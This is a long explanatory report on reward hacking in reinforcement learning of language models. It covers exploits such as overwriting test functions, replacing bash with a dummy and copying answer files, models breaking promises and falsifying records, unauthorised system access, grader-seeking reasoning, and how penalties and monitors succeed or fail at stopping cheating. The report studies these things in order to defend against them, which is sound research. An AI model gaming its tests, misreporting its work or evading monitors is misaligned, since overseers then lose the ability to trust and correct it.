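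The answer changes if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The two-room proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which includes, along with each of its policies, all sufficiently small changes to that policy's action probabilities. Two reward functions can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

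This holds because J_R is linear in the visit counts F^π. If two reward functions do not rank all policies identically and neither is constant, some change in the visit counts raises one value and lowers the other. In an open set of policies, a policy can always move slightly in that direction, and the two reward functions then rank the original policy and the new one in opposite orders.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, at least two actions, and an environment in which every state is reachable. Rewards may depend on the current state and action but not on earlier history, although the state can include that history. The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It also covers the set of stationary policies that come within any fixed margin of the best proxy value, so considering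 only policies that do well on the proxy does not avoid the problem.

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward function then has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies identically to the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The guaranteed proxy may be of little practical use, since it might differ from the true reward only by treating two policies as equal.

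The theorem implies that a patched reward is still hackable over such a set of policies unless it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Closing one loophole, or even a hundred, does not normally make the rankings match. But the theorem shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

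The definition is also very strict. It treats a tiny disagreement the same as a catastrophic one, and it includes harmless cases in which elaborate behaviour would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A neural network can represent only a small part of the space of possible policies, and that part need not contain an open set.

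*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical standard, which compares the trained policy with a starting policy. It proves a lower bound on the gain in true reward, based on the proxy reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training to maximize this bound prevents reward hacking as the paper defines it, but may also prevent useful learning, because the guarantee can't improve if doing better requires actions that the starting policy never takes.

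### Why environments are still worth fixing

Training does not reinforce an exploit that never earns reward. Developers can benefit from this even with an imperfect reward, as long as the model does not reach the remaining loopholes during training. In the earlier example, a rollout that tries a closed exploit gets an advantage of −0.26 if its group has one honest success. The update then discourages both the attempt and the searching that led to it.

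Fixing known exploits does not reliably remove the habit of searching for others. A model might look for a loophole, find none and then solve the task honestly. That rollout earns full reward, and GRPO reinforces all of its text, including the search. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an openly speculative forum post from July 2026, proposes a related explanation for why reward hacking persists as environments improve: on very hard tasks, a model may be inclined to cheat even in the rollouts where it ends up succeeding honestly, and training may strengthen that inclination.

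The same post quotes Sara Price of Anthropic as saying that strengthening environments has been the company's main defence against reward hacks. That includes fixing tasks that a model cannot solve honestly. If the answer key is wrong, an honest solution earns no reward, so any exploit that works will score higher. Even careful developers make such mistakes. According to the post, the research organisation Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, its expert-reviewed set of difficult mathematics problems.

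Tests on finished models show that hardening an environment can prevent most cheating in it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), measures such as protecting the evaluation code and restricting file access cut the share of attempts with exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success hardly changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. No single measure achieved as much as the combination, presumably because each one blocks different exploits. The models had fewer ways to cheat, but these figures don't measure whether they had become less inclined to look for exploits.

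Developers can also search for loopholes themselves, before the model in training finds them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, describes a "hack agent" that tries known exploits in each environment and looks for new ones. It found many that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover. The developers kept fixing exploits and rerunning the agent until it could find none that worked in any environment. This gives less protection if the model in training is better at finding exploits than the hack agent, and the model may improve as training goes on.

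Repairs to known exploits can also fail. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined an automated process in which one language model writes new tests to block an exploit and another judges whether they do. The researchers checked the judge by running the tests, since a valid repair must accept the reference solution and reject the exploit. The judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it had approved a test and running the test gave a conclusive result. It classified seven hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was. Running each new test on both the reference solution and the exploit would have caught these errors, though it can't reveal exploits that nobody has found yet.

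### Rollback and freeze at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these problems in the training of a leading model. The company published it on August 31, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic thinks that environments that allow cheating, or that a model cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

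In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently picked up this habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

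Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved version of the model, or *checkpoint*, from before it had learned these habits. It also changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again.

By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. Automated systems reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each one the systems flagged. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

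In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. During the freeze, it rebuilt the software and the review process, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix it. It flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated them only after repairs. Because the figure covers all these problems, the share of environments that models could exploit was presumably lower.

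Some flawed environments still got into training. The automated monitors missed some of them. They correctly flagged others, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Anthropic suspects that its investment in checking environments prevented more serious incidents, and that the remaining flaws may have contributed to the ones that occurred. In a later account of the incidents, from September 2026, it added that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. That fits what happened with Qwen3-Coder-Next, where new exploits appeared as the model became more capable.

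### Rolling back and patching

Once a model has learned an exploit, developers can patch the environment and continue training, or patch it and return to an earlier checkpoint. Patching alone changes which behavior is rewarded from then on, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever it learned while the exploit was rewarded. Further training may gradually weaken those habits, but only where they appear in rollouts and receive less reward than the alternatives.

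Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model learned after it, good and bad, but doesn't change the environment. If the loophole is still there, the model can find it again during training, which is why Anthropic changed its environments as well as rolling back.

Rolling the model back as well as patching exploit A matters most if learning A has also made the model more likely to try exploit B. Suppose the chance of trying B has risen from 0.01 percent per rollout to 1 percent. The chance that a batch of 1,024 rollouts contains B then rises from about 10 percent to almost 100 percent. A rollback returns the model to the lower chance of trying B. After a patch alone, training continues from the higher one, and each success with B is reinforced more strongly now that A is closed.

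The preliminary training in *Countdown-Code* shows that such a tendency can persist without showing in a model's behavior. After training on the o4-mini solutions, 1.2 percent of which cheated, models that had not learned to cheat through RL alone still almost never cheated. Once RL began, several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and two reached peak cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent. Khalifa, Khan and their co-authors repeated the training for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without the cheating examples. Its cheating rate then stayed near zero throughout RL, although the loophole was still open, and it reached a success rate of about 78 percent.

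That experiment suggests why a low rate of cheating after a patch is weak evidence that the model has lost the tendency, although it removed bad examples before training and did not involve a rollback. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint avoids the problem only if the checkpoint was saved before training first reinforced an exploit. In the runs by Wong and colleagues, exploits probably appeared within ten steps but took 80 or more to become dominant, so a developer who waited for obvious cheating would have had to roll back almost to the start of training.

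## How learning one exploit can make a model look for more

Suppose a model has learned to overwrite run_tests() and then receives a puzzle whose tests it cannot change. The expected answers are in a readable file two folders away. The model's next step depends on what it learned when overwriting run_tests() was rewarded.

A model that learned the narrow trick of writing its own run_tests() either does that again, which now achieves nothing, or works on the puzzle. If the model instead learned a general habit of checking for loopholes, it lists the files, opens the promising ones and finds the answers. A reward-seeking model would also copy the answers if it believed the grader checked only the output, but not if it believed the grader penalised copying.

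| What the model learned | New type of loophole | No loophole | Model comes to believe the grader wants something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow trick | Misses it | Tries the old trick or works honestly | No change |
| A habit of checking for loopholes | Often finds and uses it | Searches, then works honestly | Little change |
| Reward-seeking | Uses it if the grader seems likely to accept the result | Works honestly if that seems to earn the most | Behaviour follows the new belief |

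A model can have more than one of these tendencies. A large collection of narrow tricks looks like a general habit on any task that resembles the training tasks. Tests on *held-out exploits*, types that training did not include, help distinguish narrow tricks from a broader habit. Detecting reward-seeking is harder, because researchers have to change what the model believes about its grader.

### Cheating on tasks outside training

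In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which a bad answer earns the reward. The four training sets rewarded behaviour such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. The four test sets offered more serious exploits. In one, an AI email assistant could hide a complaint about itself from its user. In another, the model could choose code that only listed the expected outputs instead of code that solved the problem.

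The main experiment used *expert iteration*, a simple form of RL. The model wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one. After 15 rounds, it chose the bad answer on the test sets 2.6 times as often as before, on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 for the code. The model's reasoning also focused more on how someone would evaluate the answer and what the reader believed.

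In separate experiments, GPT-3.5 was trained to imitate high-scoring answers written by GPT-4. It then hacked on held-out sets at 1.3 to 2.0 times the rate of the best baseline. The baselines included models trained to imitate helpful and honest answers, and that training alone increased hacking in most settings.

These questions listed the exploit among the options, so the model only had to choose it. The study shows that an inclination to take exploits can spread, but it provides little evidence about searching for them. The same limit may apply to *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, which reports a larger effect. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on hacks that did only minor harm, its hacking rate on unseen, higher-stakes tasks rose from 28 to 78 percent.

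Learning one exploit can also make a model more likely to use another that has little in common with it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Knowing how to fool unit tests doesn't help a model flatter users, so the models must have learned something more general than how to carry out a particular exploit.

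*Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa, Khan and their co-authors, reports a similar change of method. After the models had learned to cheat at the arithmetic game Countdown, the researchers tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and showed them up to three of each problem's tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38 percent after RL, and from 4 to 41 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3 percent after preliminary training on example solutions to 17 percent after RL.

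In the arithmetic game, the cheating examples and the RL had mostly taught models to override the test. On HumanEval, the models instead copied the expected outputs into their code. Khalifa, Khan and their co-authors conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model labelled the cheats, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

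Penalising file tampering during RL on the arithmetic game also reduced cheating elsewhere. With larger penalties, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to 15 percent. How much cheating transfers therefore seems to depend on how much of it the training reinforces, and developers may limit the transfer by catching exploits early.

### Being able to find an exploit and being inclined to look

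A model that finds more loopholes after training may have become better at finding them, more willing to look, or both. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, measured the two separately. The researchers wrote roughly 750 coding problems covering 26 types of exploit. The problem descriptions included hints that could in principle let a model work out the exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13.

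After fine-tuning, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of the held-out exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5 percent. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted, although there were a few types they could find only after fine-tuning.

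The same researchers had first tried to produce reward hacking through RL. Smaller Qwen 3 models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalize hacking from one problem to another. That would also fit the results of Wong and colleagues, whose Qwen3-4B needed only one trick, because overwriting run_tests() worked on every puzzle.

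Training can also improve a model's ability to find loopholes. Liu and colleagues trained a model to find profitable strategies under historical regulations, then tested it on unseen, invented ones. Its best checkpoint found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained directly on the invented regulations. Choosing the best checkpoint somewhat inflates the result, but practice on varied real loopholes still seems to have taught the model more about searching than practice on artificial ones did.

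### A collection of tricks

The strongest evidence against a general drive comes from models that learned many different hacks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments with loopholes, without giving them documents or examples describing the exploits. They also tried to ensure that no single exploit would work in every environment, so that memorising one would not be enough.

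GPT-OSS found a near-universal exploit anyway. In one group of tasks, every test was a command that reported success through its exit code. The model therefore replaced bash, the program that ran the commands, with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote something like "let's cheat" before starting.

Both trained models attempted more hacks than the originals in environments they had not seen, and succeeded more often. One environment tested whether a model would use more processors than it was allowed to speed up a calculation. The trained model instead did the long calculations in advance and reused the results while the timer ran, a hack the researchers had not expected.

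But the transfer was inconsistent. On some tasks the models missed shortcuts that the researchers considered obvious. They often tried the first exploit they came up with and stopped, even if it failed. In a maze environment, the model could access the file containing the reward function but usually did not look for it. The few times it found the file, it exploited it.

Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of exploits and a weak drive to use them. A general drive towards reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever the reward could be gamed, but most gains came on tasks that were close to the training tasks or had an obvious scoring rule. They also offer less reassuring explanations. Their training may have been too short, it consisted almost entirely of software tasks, and it included a slight length penalty that may have discouraged exploration. Searching a file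 system makes a rollout longer, so such a penalty could suppress the search without removing the inclination to cheat.

After developers close a loophole, a model that only reuses exploits it has learned is less dangerous than one that keeps searching for new ones. The first model will probably miss a well-hidden loophole, but it may well take an easy one, particularly if the loophole resembles an exploit it has already used.

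### What a model learns before it cheats

Models can learn a lot about a grader's weaknesses before they start to exploit them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with three loopholes. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program early in a way that looked like success, or change the test software's settings.

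At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of solutions, some of which cheated, and asked whether each one was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and what would make the grader accept a wrong one. Other language models scored the replies. The score for judging correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27 of training, the score for predicting the grader's verdict at step 47, and the score for explaining exploits at step 103. Sustained cheating began only at about step 164.

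The model's reasoning about the exploits also changed. At step 40, it treated the cheating solutions as correct in 82 percent of cases. By step 200, it did so in 14 percent and acknowledged that they were wrong in 74 percent. A model can therefore start using an exploit through something close to an honest misunderstanding and still use it once its reasoning identifies it as cheating.

At about step 180, when the model was cheating in 40 percent of its answers, Beigi and colleagues copied it and continued training each copy with a different reward. In three of the copies, they closed two of the three loopholes. After 60 more steps, these models used the remaining loophole in 49 to 61 percent of their answers. The score for explaining that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did. The models replaced the closed exploits with the open one, but they weren't necessarily searching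 for something new, because the original model may already have tried all three by step 180.

The researchers trained another copy on the correct reward. Its cheating rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but it could still recognise and explain exploits almost as well as before. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, the rate climbed back to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

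The fast relapse is more worrying than the answers to the questions. An honest programmer could also explain why a cheating solution would pass, so keeping that knowledge is not a fault in itself. The model relapses partly because training can reinforce even a rare exploit again at once. If 3 percent of rollouts still contain an exploit, about 39 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one. Only a random reward brought the model's scores on the questions back to their early level, and a developer could not use a random reward to train anything useful.

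### Measuring reward-seeking by teaching opposite beliefs

None of these experiments directly shows whether a model cheats in order to satisfy its grader. An obedient model and a reward-seeking one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Asking the model about its motives, or telling it in the prompt what the grader rewards, is an unreliable test because a capable model may recognise it and tailor its answer to what the testers want.

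In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a way round this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use synthetic document finetuning to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs:

1. They choose a harmless feature of code with two alternatives, such as building a list in Python with a one-line "comprehension" or with a for-loop.
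2. They generate thousands of documents, including articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority prefers loops. The other authority may be the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The documents describe only what each authority wants and never how an AI model responds.
3. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
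4. They give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

Writing G for the grader, D for the other authority, f for the feature and ¬f for its alternative, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of answers with the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 percent of its answers and the second in 20 percent, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

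The documents need to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences because a model can otherwise assume that one shares the other's. In early trials with a single authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that users like it too.

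For comparisons across features, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds:

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives more weight to changes near 0 or 100 percent, where a rate has little room to move. A rise from 50 to 54 percent counts as 0.16, and a rise from 1 to 5 percent as 1.65.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. The gaps usually favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its role least well.

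### What the measurement found

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the RL run that built up o3's capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew during the run. Gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer exercises, and it comes from a single training run.

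The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it had learned the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, showed the same pattern.

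Training on exploits had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to tamper with unit tests during RL. On short Python tasks, the average gap in comprehension use rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points in the version that had learned to tamper. The documents never mentioned the exploits, and choosing comprehensions is unrelated to tampering, so the model had learned more than how to defeat unit tests.

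In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately formed the impression that Kimi absorbed its training less strongly and reasoned less explicitly about reward. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to another developer's model. That could lower both figures, but it does not explain why training on hacking changed Kimi less.

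The 86-point gap may still be consistent with the view that GPT-OSS learned a toolkit and no general drive towards reward. In the coding-style test, the model had already learned what the grader rewards and could provide it with no extra effort, whereas in the maze it had to explore to find out how to earn more. A model may readily do what it knows the grader rewards without working hard to discover new loopholes.

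Højmark and colleagues stress that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* provides some evidence of hacking without consistent reward-seeking. Models fine-tuned on examples of harmless hacks went on to hack in new ways. Yet on some questions they were worse than the original model at avoiding behaviour that the prompt said would be punished, whereas a consistent reward-seeker would avoid it.

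The researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the beliefs did not take hold. Fine-tuning might also change the model in ways unrelated to those beliefs. A future model might detect that someone has altered its beliefs.

### Reasoning about graders during RL

The o3 run also shows that reward-seeking can grow without much successful cheating. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied part of the same run. They define *metagaming* as a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the scenario it was given. Metagaming became more common in both alignment and capability tests, and o3 increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. The rate of successful reward hacking OpenAI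 observed in training stayed very low.

In the test where o3 could falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so it did not increase merely because the model wrote more. A more likely cause is that working out what a grader rewards helps in almost any environment, whether or not the grader has a flaw. If so, training would still reward thinking about the grader even if every loophole were closed.

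Some of this reasoning may never appear in the chain of thought. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented more and less exploitable environments differently, and the difference grew during training. Distinguishing exploitable environments from others is part of what a model must do to look for exploits selectively.

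It is less clear why a model tries to satisfy the grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested o3 checkpoints on short prompts in which the instructions called for one kind of number and a hint about the reward pointed to another. The late RL checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3, sometimes even when told that this would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning. It did not follow hints whose labels suggested something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying any conspicuous number.

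The model may simply have wanted a high score on the task in front of it. A commenter on the post argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would have been foolish to cheat so openly. The researcher replied that the model's convoluted reasoning fits almost any motive, and that the model had little reason to expect serious consequences. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other possible motives, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward. Models with these different motives could behave the same way in training but differently once the grader is gone.

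### Why training against cheating may change only beliefs

Suppose a model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, and it predicts that the grader will accept overwritten tests. Developers then start to penalise overwriting. Training could weaken the model's tendency to act on its predictions about the grader, or it could leave that tendency in place and correct the prediction. Both changes would stop the model from overwriting tests in that environment and would earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour weakening the tendency.

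Correcting the belief may also be the smaller change, because the model already adjusts its behaviour to what it expects each environment to reward and needs to learn only one more fact. It would then behave honestly where it expected a penalty but might still cheat where it expected none, including in environments whose loopholes the developers had missed.

Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by making its training more varied. For example, a game-playing agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. Developers can fix this by moving the coin, because running right then stops earning reward. More varied training cannot fix reward-seeking in this way, because the grader determines the reward in every training environment. A reward-seeking model scores the same as an obedient one when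 the grader is accurate, and higher when the grader is flawed.

This argument is a hypothesis, and it applies only to the extent that a model is reward-seeking. A narrow trick doesn't depend on a belief, so penalizing it consistently should make it rarer. Even in a reward-seeking model, training might weaken the underlying motive along with the belief.

The evidence from o3's later alignment training is ambiguous. Between the late RL checkpoint and the released model, metagaming fell only slightly in a test built around an impossible coding task, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent of samples. In the record-falsification test, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had begun to act well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

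## Penalising or discarding the exploits that a monitor catches

Developers who cannot close every loophole can try to stop training from rewarding the exploits that a monitor catches. A *penalty* lowers the reward of each flagged rollout, while *screening* leaves flagged rollouts out of the training update. Either can act on a new exploit if the monitor flags it.

### What each procedure does to the update

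In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, the standard penalty is 3 points, the same as the reward for passing the tests. A flagged exploit's reward therefore drops from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as for an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests. The training program subtracts the penalty before it calculates advantages. Wu and Tang (*When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, 2026) consider this order essential because the group's mean and standard deviation then reflect the lower reward.

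With screening, the program calculates the mean and standard deviation from the remaining rollouts. The flagged rollout contributes nothing to the part of the update that depends on reward, although the KL penalty still applies to its text.

The table shows the advantages in a group of 16 with one flagged exploit, one honest solution and fourteen failed attempts.

| Treatment | Exploit | Honest solution | Each failed attempt |
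|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.65 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Screening | left out | +3.74 | −0.27 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.26 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Penalty of 6 | −2.83 | +2.83 | 0 |

A penalty gives the exploit a negative advantage, so the update makes its text less probable. Screening does not lower that probability directly, so the exploit becomes rarer only to the extent that other behaviour becomes more common.

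That difference disappears on puzzles the model cannot solve. If the group contains one flagged exploit and fifteen failures, a penalty of 3 makes all sixteen rewards equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns no more than it would from screening. A penalty of 6 gives the exploit an advantage of −3.87 and each failure +0.26. The penalty has to exceed the reward the exploit would have earned to discourage cheating on such puzzles.

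Beyond a certain size, increasing the penalty has little further effect. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to act safely, points out that once the penalty accounts for most of the spread of rewards in a group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size. In the group from the table, a penalty of 60 would give the exploit −3.87, the honest solution +0.46 and each failure +0.24. The update would mostly teach the model to avoid being flagged and hardly teach it to solve the puzzle.

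### The December 2025 benchmark

*Steering RL Training*, the post that presented the earlier version of Wong and colleagues' environment, compared penalties and screening using several monitors. Each combination of method and monitor had three training runs of 200 steps. One monitor used the real test results, so it identified every completed exploit. The researchers also randomly flipped some of its labels to make versions that were right 90 or 70 percent of the time. The more realistic monitors were a probe and a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

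With the perfect monitor, the trained models cheated in about 0 percent of test answers under a penalty and 0.9 percent under screening. They also solved more puzzles than models trained without the loophole. The researchers had not expected this and could not fully explain it.

The 0.9 percent is also surprising, because screening had removed every completed exploit from training. Rollouts that overwrote the tests and also solved the puzzle did not count as exploits, so they passed the monitor with their full reward. GRPO then reinforced the overwriting along with the solution, so attempts to overwrite the tests kept becoming more common. A penalty does not apply to those rollouts either, but it discourages the completed exploits, which contain much of the same text.

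With the 90-percent-accurate monitor and a penalty, the average cheating rate was 15 percent, because one of the three runs learned the exploit. In that run, the monitor missed a few exploits around step 50, and those rollouts earned more reward than average. By step 100, about a fifth of all rollouts contained an exploit.

Screening did less damage to learning than penalties did. At the same monitor accuracy, screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more puzzles, probably because penalising a false alarm actively discourages good code. But a monitor that flags too much leaves the model very little to learn from. In one run, the monitor screened out more than half of the rollouts, which increased the influence of the few exploits it missed.

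The probe gave the most encouraging result. It classified only about 80 percent of rollouts correctly during training, yet none of the three runs with a probe penalty learned to cheat, and each contained at most three exploits among its 51,200 rollouts. Wong, Engels and Nanda remained optimistic in a follow-up paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, in which their best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant rise in cheating.

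### Ten runs with less specialised monitors

The November 2026 study by Wong and colleagues had less favourable results. It ran each method ten times, for 400 training steps in the coding environment, and tested monitors built with less information about the exploit. The researchers trained the ordinary probe on general examples of deception and sycophancy, unrelated to the coding puzzles. The judge, Qwen3 235B, received a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole.

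Under the standard penalty, the model still learned to cheat in most runs with either monitor. Models trained with the judge ended up slightly better at the puzzles than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse. Screening with the perfect monitor also failed in four of the ten runs. As in December, the model kept practising the overwriting in rollouts that did not count as completed exploits.

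The earlier probe probably did better because it was trained on examples of the exploit, taken from models that had already learned to cheat in this environment. It scored 0.99 at separating cheating from honest answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe in the November study scored 0.84 and caught about half of the exploits at its standard setting.

The earlier probe may also have looked better than it was because it had so few runs. A method that fails in 30 percent of runs still has a 34 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row. The December runs were also half as long.

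In November, the researchers also tried a specialised probe trained on the outputs of three unmonitored runs. It suppressed cheating in repeats of those three runs and in seven new runs with the puzzles in a different order. This supports the explanation that knowledge of the exploit matters. However, these runs used an easier set of puzzles, which by itself makes cheating less common, and the two specialised probes also differed in design.

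A developer who has enough examples of an exploit to train such a probe can often close the loophole instead. The probe is still useful when a fix is impractical, but its success is only weak evidence of how well it would catch an exploit that nobody has found.

### What cheating pays when the monitor makes mistakes

Part of the failure in November follows from the payoffs. Let s be the model's success rate at honest work, d the share of exploits the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags, and P the penalty. The average rewards are

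cheating: 3.5 − P × d

honest work: 0.5 + 3s − P × f

This assumes that every exploit would pass if the monitor missed it. A monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, with random errors, has d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. With a penalty of 3, cheating earns 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues put the reward for honest work higher, at about 1.25, using a solve rate of 35 percent, the average when cheating begins to spread. Their figure matches the formula if the monitor wrongly flags 10 percent of all honest attempts. If it flags only 10 percent of the correct ones, honest work earns about 1.45.

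More generally, honest work pays better when

P × (d − f) > 3 × (1 − s)

At the start of training, the model solves only about 20 percent of the puzzles. With a penalty of 3 and the 90-percent-accurate monitor, both sides of the inequality equal 2.4, so cheating and honest work earn the same reward. That may be why a monitor with this accuracy stopped the exploit in some December runs but not in another.

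The next table applies the formula to four monitors, using a penalty of 3 and a solve rate of 35 percent. The figures for the judge and probe come from the researchers' tests on stored answers.

| Monitor | Exploits flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Reward for cheating | Reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
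| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Ordinary probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Against the ordinary probe, cheating earned considerably more reward than not cheating from the beginning, so the model could benefit from cheating without learning anything about the probe. Cheating and not cheating earned about the same reward against the judge.

The formula also shows why weak penalties fail. If the penalty is 1.5, half the standard size, a flagged exploit still earns a reward of 2.0. At a 35 percent solve rate, honest work earns 1.55 with no false alarms, so exploiting would earn more even under a perfect monitor. In the experiments, models trained with light penalties learned the exploit despite the penalty.

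These are averages across puzzles, but GRPO compares rollouts on the same puzzle. On puzzles where the model never succeeds honestly, s is zero, and a 90-percent-accurate monitor would need a penalty above 3.75.

### Random and systematic errors

In the experiment, the monitor with 70 percent accuracy matched or outperformed both the ordinary judge and the ordinary probe at suppressing cheating and preserving learning. Based on the payoffs alone, it should have done worse than the judge, which classified 86 percent of the stored answers correctly. It probably did better than expected because its errors were random.

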